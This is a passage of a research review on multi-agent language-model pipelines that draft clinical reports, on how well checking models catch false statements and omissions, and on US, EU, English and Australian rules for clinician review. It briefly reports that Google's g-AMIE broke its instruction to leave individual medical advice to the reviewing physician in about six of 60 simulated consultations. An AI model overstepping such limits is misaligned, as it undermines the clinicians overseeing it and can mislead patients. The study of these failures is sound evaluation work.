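The better-known result is that 81.25% of the pipeline's letters needed no correction, compared with 25% of the single-instruction letters. The second figure conflicts with the paper's results section, where 11 of the 16 single-instruction letters needed changes, leaving five, or 31.25%, that did not. The pipeline did much better on either count, but the paper mentions no blinded raters. This is early evidence from a May 2024 model, and Sudarshan and colleagues conclude that people still need to verify the letters.

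Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on a larger scale in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*. Their pipeline writes artificial clinical notes from the coded data of 1,485 patient encounters. Evaluating agents criticise each note, and the software accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for revision. Repeated revision raised the acceptance rate from 69.4% to 91.4%. Since the same agents guide the revisions and help decide what passes, some of the increase may come from revisions that satisfy the agents without otherwise improving the notes. A clinician could estimate how much by comparing the first and final versions of a sample of notes.

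### Giving a single model the same computation

A pipeline with 13 calls may do better simply because it uses more computation. Researchers can make the test fairer by letting the single model reason for longer or answer several times. None of the report-writing comparisons above gave the single model equal computation, although Grolleau and colleagues published the cost of each system.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBoard*, put 200 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-V3 in several arrangements:

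| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 77.5% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 87.3% |
| Several reasoned answers, with the most common one chosen | 89.9% |
| MedAgents, a multi-agent discussion | 85.25% |

MedAgents scored nearly eight percentage points higher than a single direct answer but nearly five points lower than repeated answers. The test did not exactly equalise computation, but it shows that a single direct answer is a weak baseline.

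Votes are easy to count on exam questions, which have one correct answer, but not on reports. Zhu and colleagues also tested a writing task, in which nine agents, including a "project director" and a "proofreader", rewrote medical texts for the general public. On ROUGE-L, an overlap score, the agents scored lower than one plain instruction on three of five collections of text, and lower than one detailed instruction with two examples on four. Overlap scores can miss improvements in accuracy, as with MARCH, but the result gives no reason to expect that more roles always produce better text.

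Agents did better than a single model on a task that involved analysing hospital data and writing up the results. The single model produced no report in about 15 of 25 attempts, compared with three for a multi-agent system called SmolAgents. However, the agents could run code, while the single model could only write it. Another multi-agent system, Owl, failed about as often as the single model.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to doubt pipelines. Suppose one agent turns the source X into an intermediate text Y, and a second agent writes the report Z from Y alone. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, then states that

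I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much information one text carries about another. The report can't contain more information about the patient's record than the intermediate text did. A single model that reads everything avoids this loss.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require combining several facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5 families. Single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems when both had the same number of tokens for reasoning.

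The argument assumes that the single model makes perfect use of everything it reads. Tran and Kiela predict that pipelines become competitive when it doesn't, which may happen with long hospital records. A model that receives a dozen notes at once can overlook a line in the middle, while MedAgentBrief's model has to consider each note separately. It also reads every note directly, which avoids some of the loss from passing on extracts. MedAgentBrief's gain in completeness could therefore be real, but it might shrink with newer models that handle long texts better.

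*PACE* (2026) compiles results from tests outside medicine. In 18 comparisons on software tasks with the same number of iterations, multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents. Each comparison used only 20 tasks, so the average gap is less than one task. Multi-agent methods did better in only one of the tests with matched computation, where two of them beat repeated answers by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

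Adding one more condition to Grolleau's test could settle the question for discharge summaries. GPT-4o would receive all the notes for the same 30 patients, then reread and revise its own summary until it had used as many tokens as the pipeline.

### Why agents share blind spots

A checking agent is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the writing agent. Agents based on the same model learned from the same data, so they tend to misread the same passages. In clinical notes, "d/c" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue". If the writing agent misreads "ramipril d/c" to mean that the patient goes home on ramipril, a checking agent based on the same model may well agree.

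Suppose a writing agent makes 100 errors and a checking agent usually catches 80% of errors. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, 20 errors remain. If the checking agent shares the misunderstanding behind 60 of the errors and misses all of those, it catches 32 of the other 40, and 68 remain. These numbers are invented, but they show how a checker that did well on unrelated errors could miss many more in a pipeline where it shares the writing agent's misunderstandings.

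Different instructions may reduce the overlap, since a model can sometimes detect an error when told to look for one. Extra evidence probably helps more. The first reviser in MARCH had retrieved reports that the resident agent did not have, and it improved the draft considerably. Additional fellow agents with the same underlying model and similar evidence added little.

Using different models doesn't guarantee a better result. In the exam test by Zhu and colleagues, a discussion between DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models scored 78.0%, while MedAgents, in which every agent used DeepSeek-V3, scored 85.25%. The two systems also organise their discussions differently, so the mix of models may not be the cause of the lower score. Different models can also miss the same error when the source is wrong, as with the copied medicine list.

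### MedAgentBrief in use at Stanford

The Stanford pilot, published in JAMA Network Open in May 2026, is the main test of a report-writing pipeline in routine care. MedAgentBrief, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges over ten weeks. The 11 physicians used text from a draft in 219 of the final summaries (57%).

They gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and unsupported statements in two. They also rated the harm that each draft could cause if nobody edited it:

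| Potential harm | Drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild | 11 |
| Moderate | 1 |
| Severe | 0 |

A Stanford University news article gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, but that figure would bring the total number of drafts to 110. The physicians thought even mild harm was unlikely for nine of the 11 drafts in the table.

These ratings probably make the drafts look somewhat better than they were. Physicians commented on 40% of the summaries in which they used a draft but only 7% of those in which they did not, so if they ignored the worst drafts, most of those would be missing from the feedback. The physicians also worked on a unit with less severely ill patients, and they could report only the errors they noticed.

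In the San Francisco study, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries averaged 1.75 omissions each, but the gap between that result and the 25% can't be attributed to the pipeline. The San Francisco reviewers checked the summaries against all the notes as part of a study, while the Stanford physicians gave feedback during their working day. The model and the patients were different too.

The single-arm pilot compared the ten weeks with the months before them. It had no comparison group that worked as usual or received drafts from a single model call. The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (P = .03), while their rating of mental workload did not change significantly. The drop in burnout may partly reflect temporary enthusiasm for a new tool or other changes on the unit.

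Seven physicians had earlier data on how long they spent in discharge summaries. Five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The overall change could be due to chance (P = .13). According to Stanford University, physicians believed they had saved more than ten minutes. The researchers think checking a draft feels like less effort than writing one. The physicians may also have spent less time reading notes elsewhere in the record, which a log of time spent in the summary wouldn't capture.

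The hospital kept MedAgentBrief in routine use for another six months after the pilot, then switched it off in April 2026 because the hospital's record supplier was about to introduce a similar tool. Physicians reviewed the drafts throughout, so the pilot shows that a pipeline can produce drafts they want to use, but not what would happen if the hospital sent those drafts out unread.

### Pipelines before and after a physician's review

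Google's g-AMIE is also a multi-agent system. In the 60 consultations that *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes, it interviewed simulated patients and then drafted a note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. It had instructions to leave individual medical advice to the physician who reviewed its work. Two control groups, one of primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same job under the same rules.

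After the physician's review, evaluators rated g-AMIE's notes and messages higher than those of both control groups. The system also asked about 64.2% of the symptoms that can signal a serious illness, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the control groups. It followed the rule against individual advice in 90% of the 60 consultations, but in about six it told a patient something that should have waited for the physician.

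The rules probably suited the software better than the clinicians, who normally explain their thinking to patients and decide on treatment during the visit. The study also didn't test a single-model version of g-AMIE, so its results support the whole system, including the interview, but can't show what dividing the work among agents contributed.

No published study appears to compare a pipeline's unreviewed reports with simpler drafts that clinicians have reviewed. The g-AMIE study comes closest, but it compared a single pipeline's output with and without review. Evaluators found no significant improvement in the system's diagnoses and plans after physicians edited them, though the consultations were simulated and the physicians had not met the patient. In the Kyoto trial, review improved the drafts, but they came from a single small model.

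A direct comparison would need reports on the same patients written in at least three ways: by a pipeline alone, by a single model with clinician review, and by unaided clinicians as a baseline. Blinded reviewers with the full record would need to count serious omissions as well as false statements. Otherwise, a pipeline could score better for removing false statements even if its report left out a patient's suicide plan.

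## Can a checking model replace the reviewing clinician?

On current evidence, a checking model cannot replace the reviewing clinician. Checking models come close to clinicians at judging whether a patient's notes support a given statement, but they are much worse at detecting omissions from a report. When checkers had to identify the important facts themselves, the best one caught only about a third of the notes with an omission at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

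### Support checks and omission checks

A support check tests whether each statement in the report has a basis in the source. An omission check tests whether the report leaves out any important facts from the source.

Suppose the notes on the woman with pneumonia contain only this: "Day 2: new atrial fibrillation, started apixaban. Day 4: kidney function down, stopped ramipril. Day 6: ate a good breakfast, home today, GP to repeat kidney test in a week." A model drafts: "She developed atrial fibrillation and we started apixaban. Her kidney function fell and we stopped ramipril."

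A support check correctly passes all four statements, although the kidney test is missing. An omission check needs a list of the facts that should be there:

| Fact the report should contain | In the draft? |
|---|---|
| New atrial fibrillation | Yes |
| Started apixaban | Yes |
| Stopped ramipril after kidney function fell | Yes |
| Family doctor to repeat kidney test in a week | No |

The check finds the omission only because the kidney test is on the list. If whoever wrote the list had forgotten the test, the draft would have passed. The list can't include everything in the notes either, because the draft would then fail for leaving out the breakfast.

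### Checking statements against the record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks hospital courses against the patient's notes. It splits the hospital course into statements and the notes into short facts, then retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts for each statement. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labels the statement "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed". In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a ventilator. The nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the statement got the label "not supported".

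The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 intensive care patients. Some came from the hospital courses that clinicians had written and the rest from new ones by the same Llama model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and their majority vote became the reference label. Other physicians settled the 478 cases in which all three had disagreed. These are the results for the model-written hospital courses:

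| Unit of text | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. They compare its 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for single claims.

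The two columns also measure different things. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so a clinician will usually agree with the majority more often than with one colleague. For example, two clinicians who each match the reference 94% of the time, and make unrelated mistakes, agree with each other only about 89% of the time. If clinicians' mistakes are unrelated, VeriFact did somewhat worse than an individual clinician on single claims and about as well on sentences.

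High overall agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are true. For individual claims in the model-written text, the clinicians' agreement fell to 34.0% when at least one of them had chosen "not supported". Some of that fall is inevitable, because the selection leaves out every claim that all three accepted. But 34% is close to the result if only two of the three clinicians agreed on each claim, so all three rarely rejected the same one. The reference is therefore least certain for claims that may be unsupported, which are the most important ones for a checker to judge correctly.

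VeriFact did worse on text that clinicians had written, which included information they had learned at the bedside or from notes outside the dataset. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, it matched the reference on only 79.2% of single claims. They expect its performance on model drafts to fall towards that level once clinicians add their own knowledge. It also treats everything in the record as true, including an outdated medicine list copied forward.

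Credentialed researchers can get the labelled statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) and test newer models on them, but a newer model would still not find omissions this way.

### How often unsafe text passes

A reviewing clinician also has to decide whether an error matters. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had 12 physicians grade 840 model-written texts on four levels, from no risk to high risk. The two lower levels count as safe and the two upper as unsafe.

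The researchers then tested whether models could reproduce the grades, before and after a training method called MedVAL. GPT-4o writes a clean text and a version with deliberate errors of a chosen severity, then estimates how badly each departs from the source. The training uses only examples in which the estimates closely match the intended severity, so it needs no physician labels. The following shares come from the published sensitivity and specificity:

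| Checking model | Unsafe texts passed, before | Unsafe texts passed, after | Safe texts flagged, before | Safe texts flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 20.8% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.6% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 16.1% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.4% | 8.1% | 4.0% | 44.0% |

GPT-4o passed about one unsafe text in six before training and one in five afterwards. Training made it more lenient, so it also raised fewer false alarms. The small Llama model became stricter and flagged almost half of the safe texts after training.

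A checking model can let a serious error through. The findings in one chest X-ray report said that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the impression read "Suggestive of pneumonia". The physician graded the text high risk. GPT-4o graded it low risk before training, but identified the error after training.

These rates may not carry over to a hospital. The researchers asked for errors in about three quarters of the texts, and more than half of the texts were unsafe. Some tasks, such as answering questions about medicines, don't produce clinical reports. Missing claims made up only 14.0% of the errors that physicians identified, compared with 45.7% for fabricated claims, so the results provide little evidence about omissions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

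### Contradictions within 638 CT reports

A checking model can also compare the parts of a report with each other, without needing the scan or the notes. Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, did this with 638 CT reports that 15 radiologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center had dictated in 2023 and 2024. Three of the system's four agents only sorted sentences under standard headings. The fourth, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, looked for errors and took about 25 seconds per report.

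It flagged 90 reports (14.1%), rating six as critical, 40 as major and 44 as minor. Two radiologists then examined a sample of 45 reports, 41 of them flagged:

| Suspected error | Flagged among 638 | Correct flags in sample | False flags in sample | Radiologists disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction between or within sections | 80 | 27 | 5 | 3 |
| No record that anyone passed on a critical finding | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
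| Anatomy that doesn't fit the patient's sex | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The false alarm about anatomy arose because the model mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's. Both radiologists, who co-wrote the paper, rated the checking as good or excellent in 38 of the 45 reports and as fair in the other seven.

The check found real errors in reports that board-certified radiologists had written. The number of errors it missed is unknown because the sample included only four of the 548 unflagged reports. In one report, one radiologist noticed references to two different operations on the rectum, which the model and the other radiologist had overlooked.

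This kind of check also can't find an abnormality that the radiologist missed on the scan.

### A jury that receives the list

The MedFactEval jury, the ten models that Grolleau and colleagues used to score MedAgentBrief's summaries, performed an omission check. The researchers tested the jury against the majority vote of seven physicians. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

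κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose the jury and the panel each mark 65% of the facts as present. By chance they would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, of the facts. If they actually agree on 91.4%, kappa is (0.914 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.81.

The jury's kappa for the GPT-4o summaries was 0.81, which the paper writes as 81%. Individual physicians averaged 67% when the researchers compared each one with the majority of the other six. In the example with 90 facts, a kappa of 67% corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the facts, so the jury would agree on roughly six more facts than a physician. The 95% interval for the difference in kappa runs from −1 to 29 percentage points, so the jury may be no better than a single physician.

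On summaries by DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 75%, two points above the physicians' average. The researchers report strong evidence (P < .001) that the jury was at most 10 points worse than a physician. But their 95% interval for the difference, −11 to 15 points, extends past that limit, which is inconsistent with such a small P value.

The jury also had to look only for facts that physicians had already picked from a finished discharge summary, sometimes starting from a model's suggestions. A checker in routine use would have no such list, because a hospital that uses a model to draft the summary has no finished one to take it from. The list also had only three facts per patient, so a summary could pass without the repeat kidney test if nobody had picked that test.

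### Omission checks without a list

Fox and his co-authors tested checkers that receive no list in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 companion to their scribe audit. They needed notes with exactly one known omission, but they could not use clinicians' notes from public collections as complete originals because all 98 they examined differed materially from the transcript.

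They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to include them, and made flawed copies, removing a fact in 293 and adding or altering one in 202. The main test covered 112 consultations.

The researchers gave a judge model from OpenAI's GPT family the transcript and one note at a time. They tried eight designs, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often a flawed copy scored below its clean original, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. They also measured how often each design flagged notes with omissions and how often it flagged clean notes.

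| Checker | Ranking, false content | Ranking, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes/no design | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline that checks each fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call that lists facts first | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best ordinary design recognised false content well but flagged notes with an omission barely more often than clean ones. The yes/no design caught more omissions but also flagged a third of the clean notes. Neither repeated votes nor an automatic search for better instructions solved the problem.

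Rewording the instructions given to checking models didn't fix their low detection rate either. One such model, used in the authors' own evaluation product, had a prompt stating that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not improve detection. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, with false alarms at 12.1%.

According to the researchers, omissions are harder for the model to detect than false statements because they leave it no text to compare with the transcript. Both of the more successful methods replace the general search for omissions with questions about particular facts. In the pipeline, one model call lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another removes weak items and grades the remaining facts, about 38, by importance. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the software flags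 the note if a critical one is absent.

In a separate test on 47 consultations, an ordinary judge had a ranking score of 0.570 for omissions. Giving it the list of facts raised the score to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which had to give a verdict on every fact, reached 0.786. About a third of the gain came from having the list and the rest from judging each fact separately. Without the list, giving the ordinary judge more room to reason raised its score to 0.670.

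The choice of facts matters too. A cruder version that checked about 62 unfiltered facts flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. Similarly, the summary of the woman with pneumonia would have failed if the list of facts had included the breakfast.

The single call does all of these steps at once and costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. It catches more omissions than the pipeline but returns only a score, so a clinician would have to reread the whole note. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, but it is poor at recognising false content, so a hospital would also need to run a support check.

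### Omissions that still escape

Even for omissions graded critical, the pipeline flagged only 39.7% of notes and the single call flagged 58.9%. Both methods did worst when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The single call flagged 53.3% of notes from which the researchers had removed every trace of the fact, but only four of the 57 notes that still restated it in full, and the pipeline flagged none of the 57.

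In 55 of 61 notes that still mentioned the fact, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Such a note may not seem to have an omission, but if the kidney test appears in the account of the stay and not in the box for requests to the family doctor, a doctor who reads only the box will miss it.

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 real notes from the scribe audit. The panel of models in that audit had verified an omission in 87 notes and no error of any kind in the other 174. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission, but also 44.2% of the others. With a stricter threshold, the figures were 32.2% and 5.2%.

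In the audit, about 154 in every 1,000 notes had a verified omission. At the stricter threshold, the single call would flag about 50 of those notes and miss 104. It would also flag 44 notes with no verified omission, though some of these might have real omissions because the audit panel was strict about what it verified.

The study didn't have clinicians do the same task, so it can't show whether they would have caught more than the checking model. It cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed model-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, both for omissions and for false statements. Other published detection rates for human reviewers go up to about 92%, depending on the task and whether the reviewer had the source. A checker that catches a third of omissions may therefore be no worse than a hurried clinician without the source,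 but it leaves most omissions in the record.

The pipeline may have had an advantage because it worked much like the process the researchers used to build the test. On ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, a physician who didn't know which checker had given which verdict sided with the pipeline every time, but that physician was one of the authors. The results also depend on the model. Without a list, an ordinary judge from Google's Gemini family flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of clean ones, though it was still much better at recognising false content than omissions.

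### What agreement with clinicians can establish

A model that agrees closely with a panel can answer the same question from the same material, but its remaining disagreements may still be harmful. For example, if 20 of 1,000 statements are dangerous errors, a checker that accepts every statement agrees with a perfect panel 98% of the time but misses all 20 errors.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a serious error. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports, all meant to be clinically significant. Board-certified radiologists graded 71% of the planted unsupported findings as insignificant, since an extra finding is often benign. Two radiologists' error counts for the same reports had a rank correlation of about 0.70, where 1 would mean they ranked the reports in the same order. At Moffitt, the two radiologists disagreed on 15 of 45 reports about whether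 the checker had rated the severity correctly.

Written rules can reduce disagreement between checking models. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models that graded the importance of facts without a rubric had a kappa of only 0.18, while a different pair with a written rubric reached 0.66. Clinicians still have to decide whether the rubric reflects what matters to patients.

The most direct test of whether a checking model could replace the reviewing clinician would be to have each review the same drafts, then count the serious errors left in each set of reports. None of these studies did this. The test would also need a group in which clinicians saw the model's flags, because clinicians and the model may catch different errors.

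Even a perfect checker could use only what someone had recorded. Suppose the woman with pneumonia tells a doctor on the ward that she takes ibuprofen for her knees, which could explain the fall in her kidney function, and nobody writes it down. A summary without the ibuprofen would pass both a support check and an omission check. The doctor who spoke to her could add it, and the junior doctor could find out by asking her. A support check would then flag the correct addition, because the notes never mention ibuprofen.

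## When do law and professional rules require clinician review?

As of late 2026, hospitals in the United States, England and Germany generally need a clinician to be accountable for what goes into a patient's record. Few laws explicitly require a clinician to read a model's draft. Most of the pressure to review comes from rules on signatures, professional duties to keep accurate records, and liability for harm.

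Four duties are easy to confuse:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The clinician, through a system the hospital provides | Authenticating an entry in the record |
| Reviewing | The clinician | Reading and correcting what the model wrote |
| Telling the patient | The clinician or the institution | Disclosing that AI was involved |
| Device assessment | The software's manufacturer | Showing that the product meets medical device law |

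Meeting one duty doesn't satisfy the others. A doctor can sign a draft without reading it, or carefully review a draft from software that never had its required device assessment.

### Signatures under Medicare

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people, to ensure that every medical record entry is legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. The rule makes no exception for text that a model drafted.

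The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explains the condition to hospital inspectors in *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009). A hospital must require each author to take a specific action to verify that an entry is accurate and that they wrote it or are responsible for it. An entry must also contain enough information on its subject to support continuity of care. A discharge summary that leaves out the repeat kidney test arguably fails that standard.

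Under the guidelines, practitioners can't authenticate an entry they are unable to review, such as one that hasn't been transcribed yet. A hospital also can't treat silence as approval, so software that files a draft after 24 hours unless the doctor objects would break the rule. Nobody else may use a practitioner's authentication code.

The passage on authentication is older than today's language models, but CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list it among its changes.

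The rule is hard to enforce against a doctor who signs without reading. A doctor who signs a draft two seconds after opening it leaves a signature, date and time, just as one who spent ten minutes checking it does. Inspectors look for these marks in a sample of records, but the survey procedures don't include comparing a summary with the notes it is based on.

### Review of AI-created records in Texas

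The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, explicitly requires practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes" to review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also act within their licence, use AI only where no other law forbids it, and tell their patients about the use.

Deciding which reports fall under "diagnostic purposes" is difficult. Under the law, the term includes recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on a patient's record, so it probably covers a draft that suggests when to restart ramipril but may not cover one that only summarizes the notes.

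The history of the bill supports this narrower reading. The version introduced in the Texas Legislature covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes", and the enacted law dropped the words "or other". The official *Bill Analysis* still has the broader wording, so a hospital that relied on it would overestimate what the law covers. However, the review condition refers to "all records created with artificial intelligence", so a court could decide that a doctor who uses AI for any diagnostic purpose must review every AI-written record, including plain summaries.

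Pierce's summary for the Texas Medical Association, *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, and TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* both keep the diagnostic limit, but neither resolves whether an AI-drafted summary counts as diagnostic. A cautious hospital would review and disclose in every case, since the burden is small compared with the penalties.

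The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. The limit rises to $250,000 if someone knowingly uses protected health information for financial gain. After three violations, a licensing agency may suspend or revoke a practitioner's licence.

### A choice between review and a label in California

Under California's *AB 3030* (2024), health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Section 1339.75 of the California Health and Safety Code requires the disclaimer at both the start and end of an audio message, and throughout a video.

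These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the communication. The Medical Board of California (2024) listed this exemption among the late amendments to the bill, along with the board's jurisdiction over doctors who break the law. The National Law Review reported that the law took effect on 1 January 2025. In August 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still described the disclaimer requirement as existing law.

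A clinic can therefore have a clinician review the message and send it without a label, or label it and send it without review. The law encourages review but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and a patient who receives an unlabelled message can't tell whether a clinician wrote it, reviewed it or just clicked to approve it.

### When the FDA treats a drafting tool as a device

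The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software, so a clinician who signs an unread draft doesn't break an FDA rule. The agency states its current position in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but nonbinding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier.

Decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
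2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For reporting tools, this leads to different answers depending on the input and the intended reader:

| What the software does | FDA's position |
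|---|---|
| Produces patient summaries such as discharge papers for a clinician | Meets the third criterion, and is not a device if it also meets the other three |
| Turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with one specific diagnostic recommendation | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, provided the other criteria are met |
| Does the same but also analyses the image | A device |
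| Gives recommendations to patients or their carers | A device |

The FDA's example in the second row resembles tools that write an impression from dictated findings. It describes a summary that a professional should review, revise and finalise. A company that sold the same tool to release summaries without review could no longer rely on that example. The American College of Radiology reads the 2026 guidance as confirming that any function that analyses images to produce diagnostic recommendations needs FDA oversight.

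For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that it alert users to missing or corrupted inputs. With a tool like the one in Groningen, which had no direct access to laboratory results, a note in the draft that those results were not used would let the doctor know to look for them.

Whether the FDA treats an AI scribe as a medical device depends on what each of its functions does. Digital Trends is therefore too general in writing that US regulators have chosen not to classify AI scribes as medical devices, but a scribe that only turns a conversation into a note can reach the market without an FDA assessment. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, said in HealthDay (2026) that no federal safeguard existed to vet scribe software.

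### Less federal disclosure about AI tools

Another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), certifies electronic record systems. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a rule ONC finalised in 2023 made developers of certified systems disclose 31 facts about each AI tool that supports decisions, including how they had built and validated it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label.

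ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The agency had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it went ahead with the cuts for AI. Developers no longer have to supply the model card or follow the rule's risk management requirements for predictive tools. They can also attest that they design their systems with safety in mind instead of testing them with users and reporting the results.

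ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents these changes as a way to cut costs and support innovation. HealthDay reported in May, when the rule was still a proposal, that federal officials had also argued that few clinicians opened the model cards. The American Hospital Association replied that the data were critical for trust and patient safety. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could raise liability costs.

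A hospital's purchasing or safety team could use the cards on everyone's behalf, so low use by individual clinicians is a weak argument against them. Those teams will now have to negotiate for the information the cards contain. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises healthcare providers to review their software contracts for this reason.

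HTI-5 does not change the duty to sign. A doctor in a Medicare hospital must still verify that an entry is accurate, but is less assured of being able to find out how the tool that wrote it performs.

### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

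Neither article requires a clinician to read every draft. A hospital could assign trained staff to monitor a reporting system, with the power to stop it, and still send out reports that none of them has read. That probably would not count as effective oversight of a system that can miss a tumour, but under the Act the answer depends on the risks and context of each use.

Medical device law largely determines which reporting tools count as high-risk. An AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by an outside body. Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need an outside assessment. A model that writes findings from X-rays clearly falls in those classes. Software that only stores or transmits documents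 is normally not a device.

Tools that draft discharge summaries are harder to classify. A manufacturer can argue that its tool only condenses existing documents, while a regulator can reply that a family doctor will use the summary to decide on treatment. Classification depends heavily on the purpose the manufacturer declares, so two similar products can have different obligations.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already applies.

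### England, Australia and the professional bodies

NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. According to O'Kane and colleagues, safe use under the guidance requires a prior risk assessment, and clinicians are expected to check the output. Under the guidance, a scribe that summarises a conversation is probably a medical device, which needs at least class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Manufacturers of ordinary class I products declare their own compliance, so registration doesn't mean the MHRA has tested the scribe's notes.

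The guidance is not a statute, but English doctors also answer to the General Medical Council, which can restrict or remove their right to practise. Its professional standards require doctors to take reasonable steps to check that the information they communicate is accurate, and not to leave out relevant information deliberately. A doctor who signs a letter without reading it would probably breach the duty to check, while a doctor who reviews a letter carefully but misses an omission would not have left the information out deliberately.

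Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, does not treat software that only transcribes or translates a consultation as a device, but it does regulate an AI scribe that proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician never mentioned. Ahpra, which registers the country's health practitioners, holds them responsible for the accuracy of records they create with AI. Digital Trends reports that Australian health authorities also warned doctors in 2026 against relying too heavily on unvetted transcription software.

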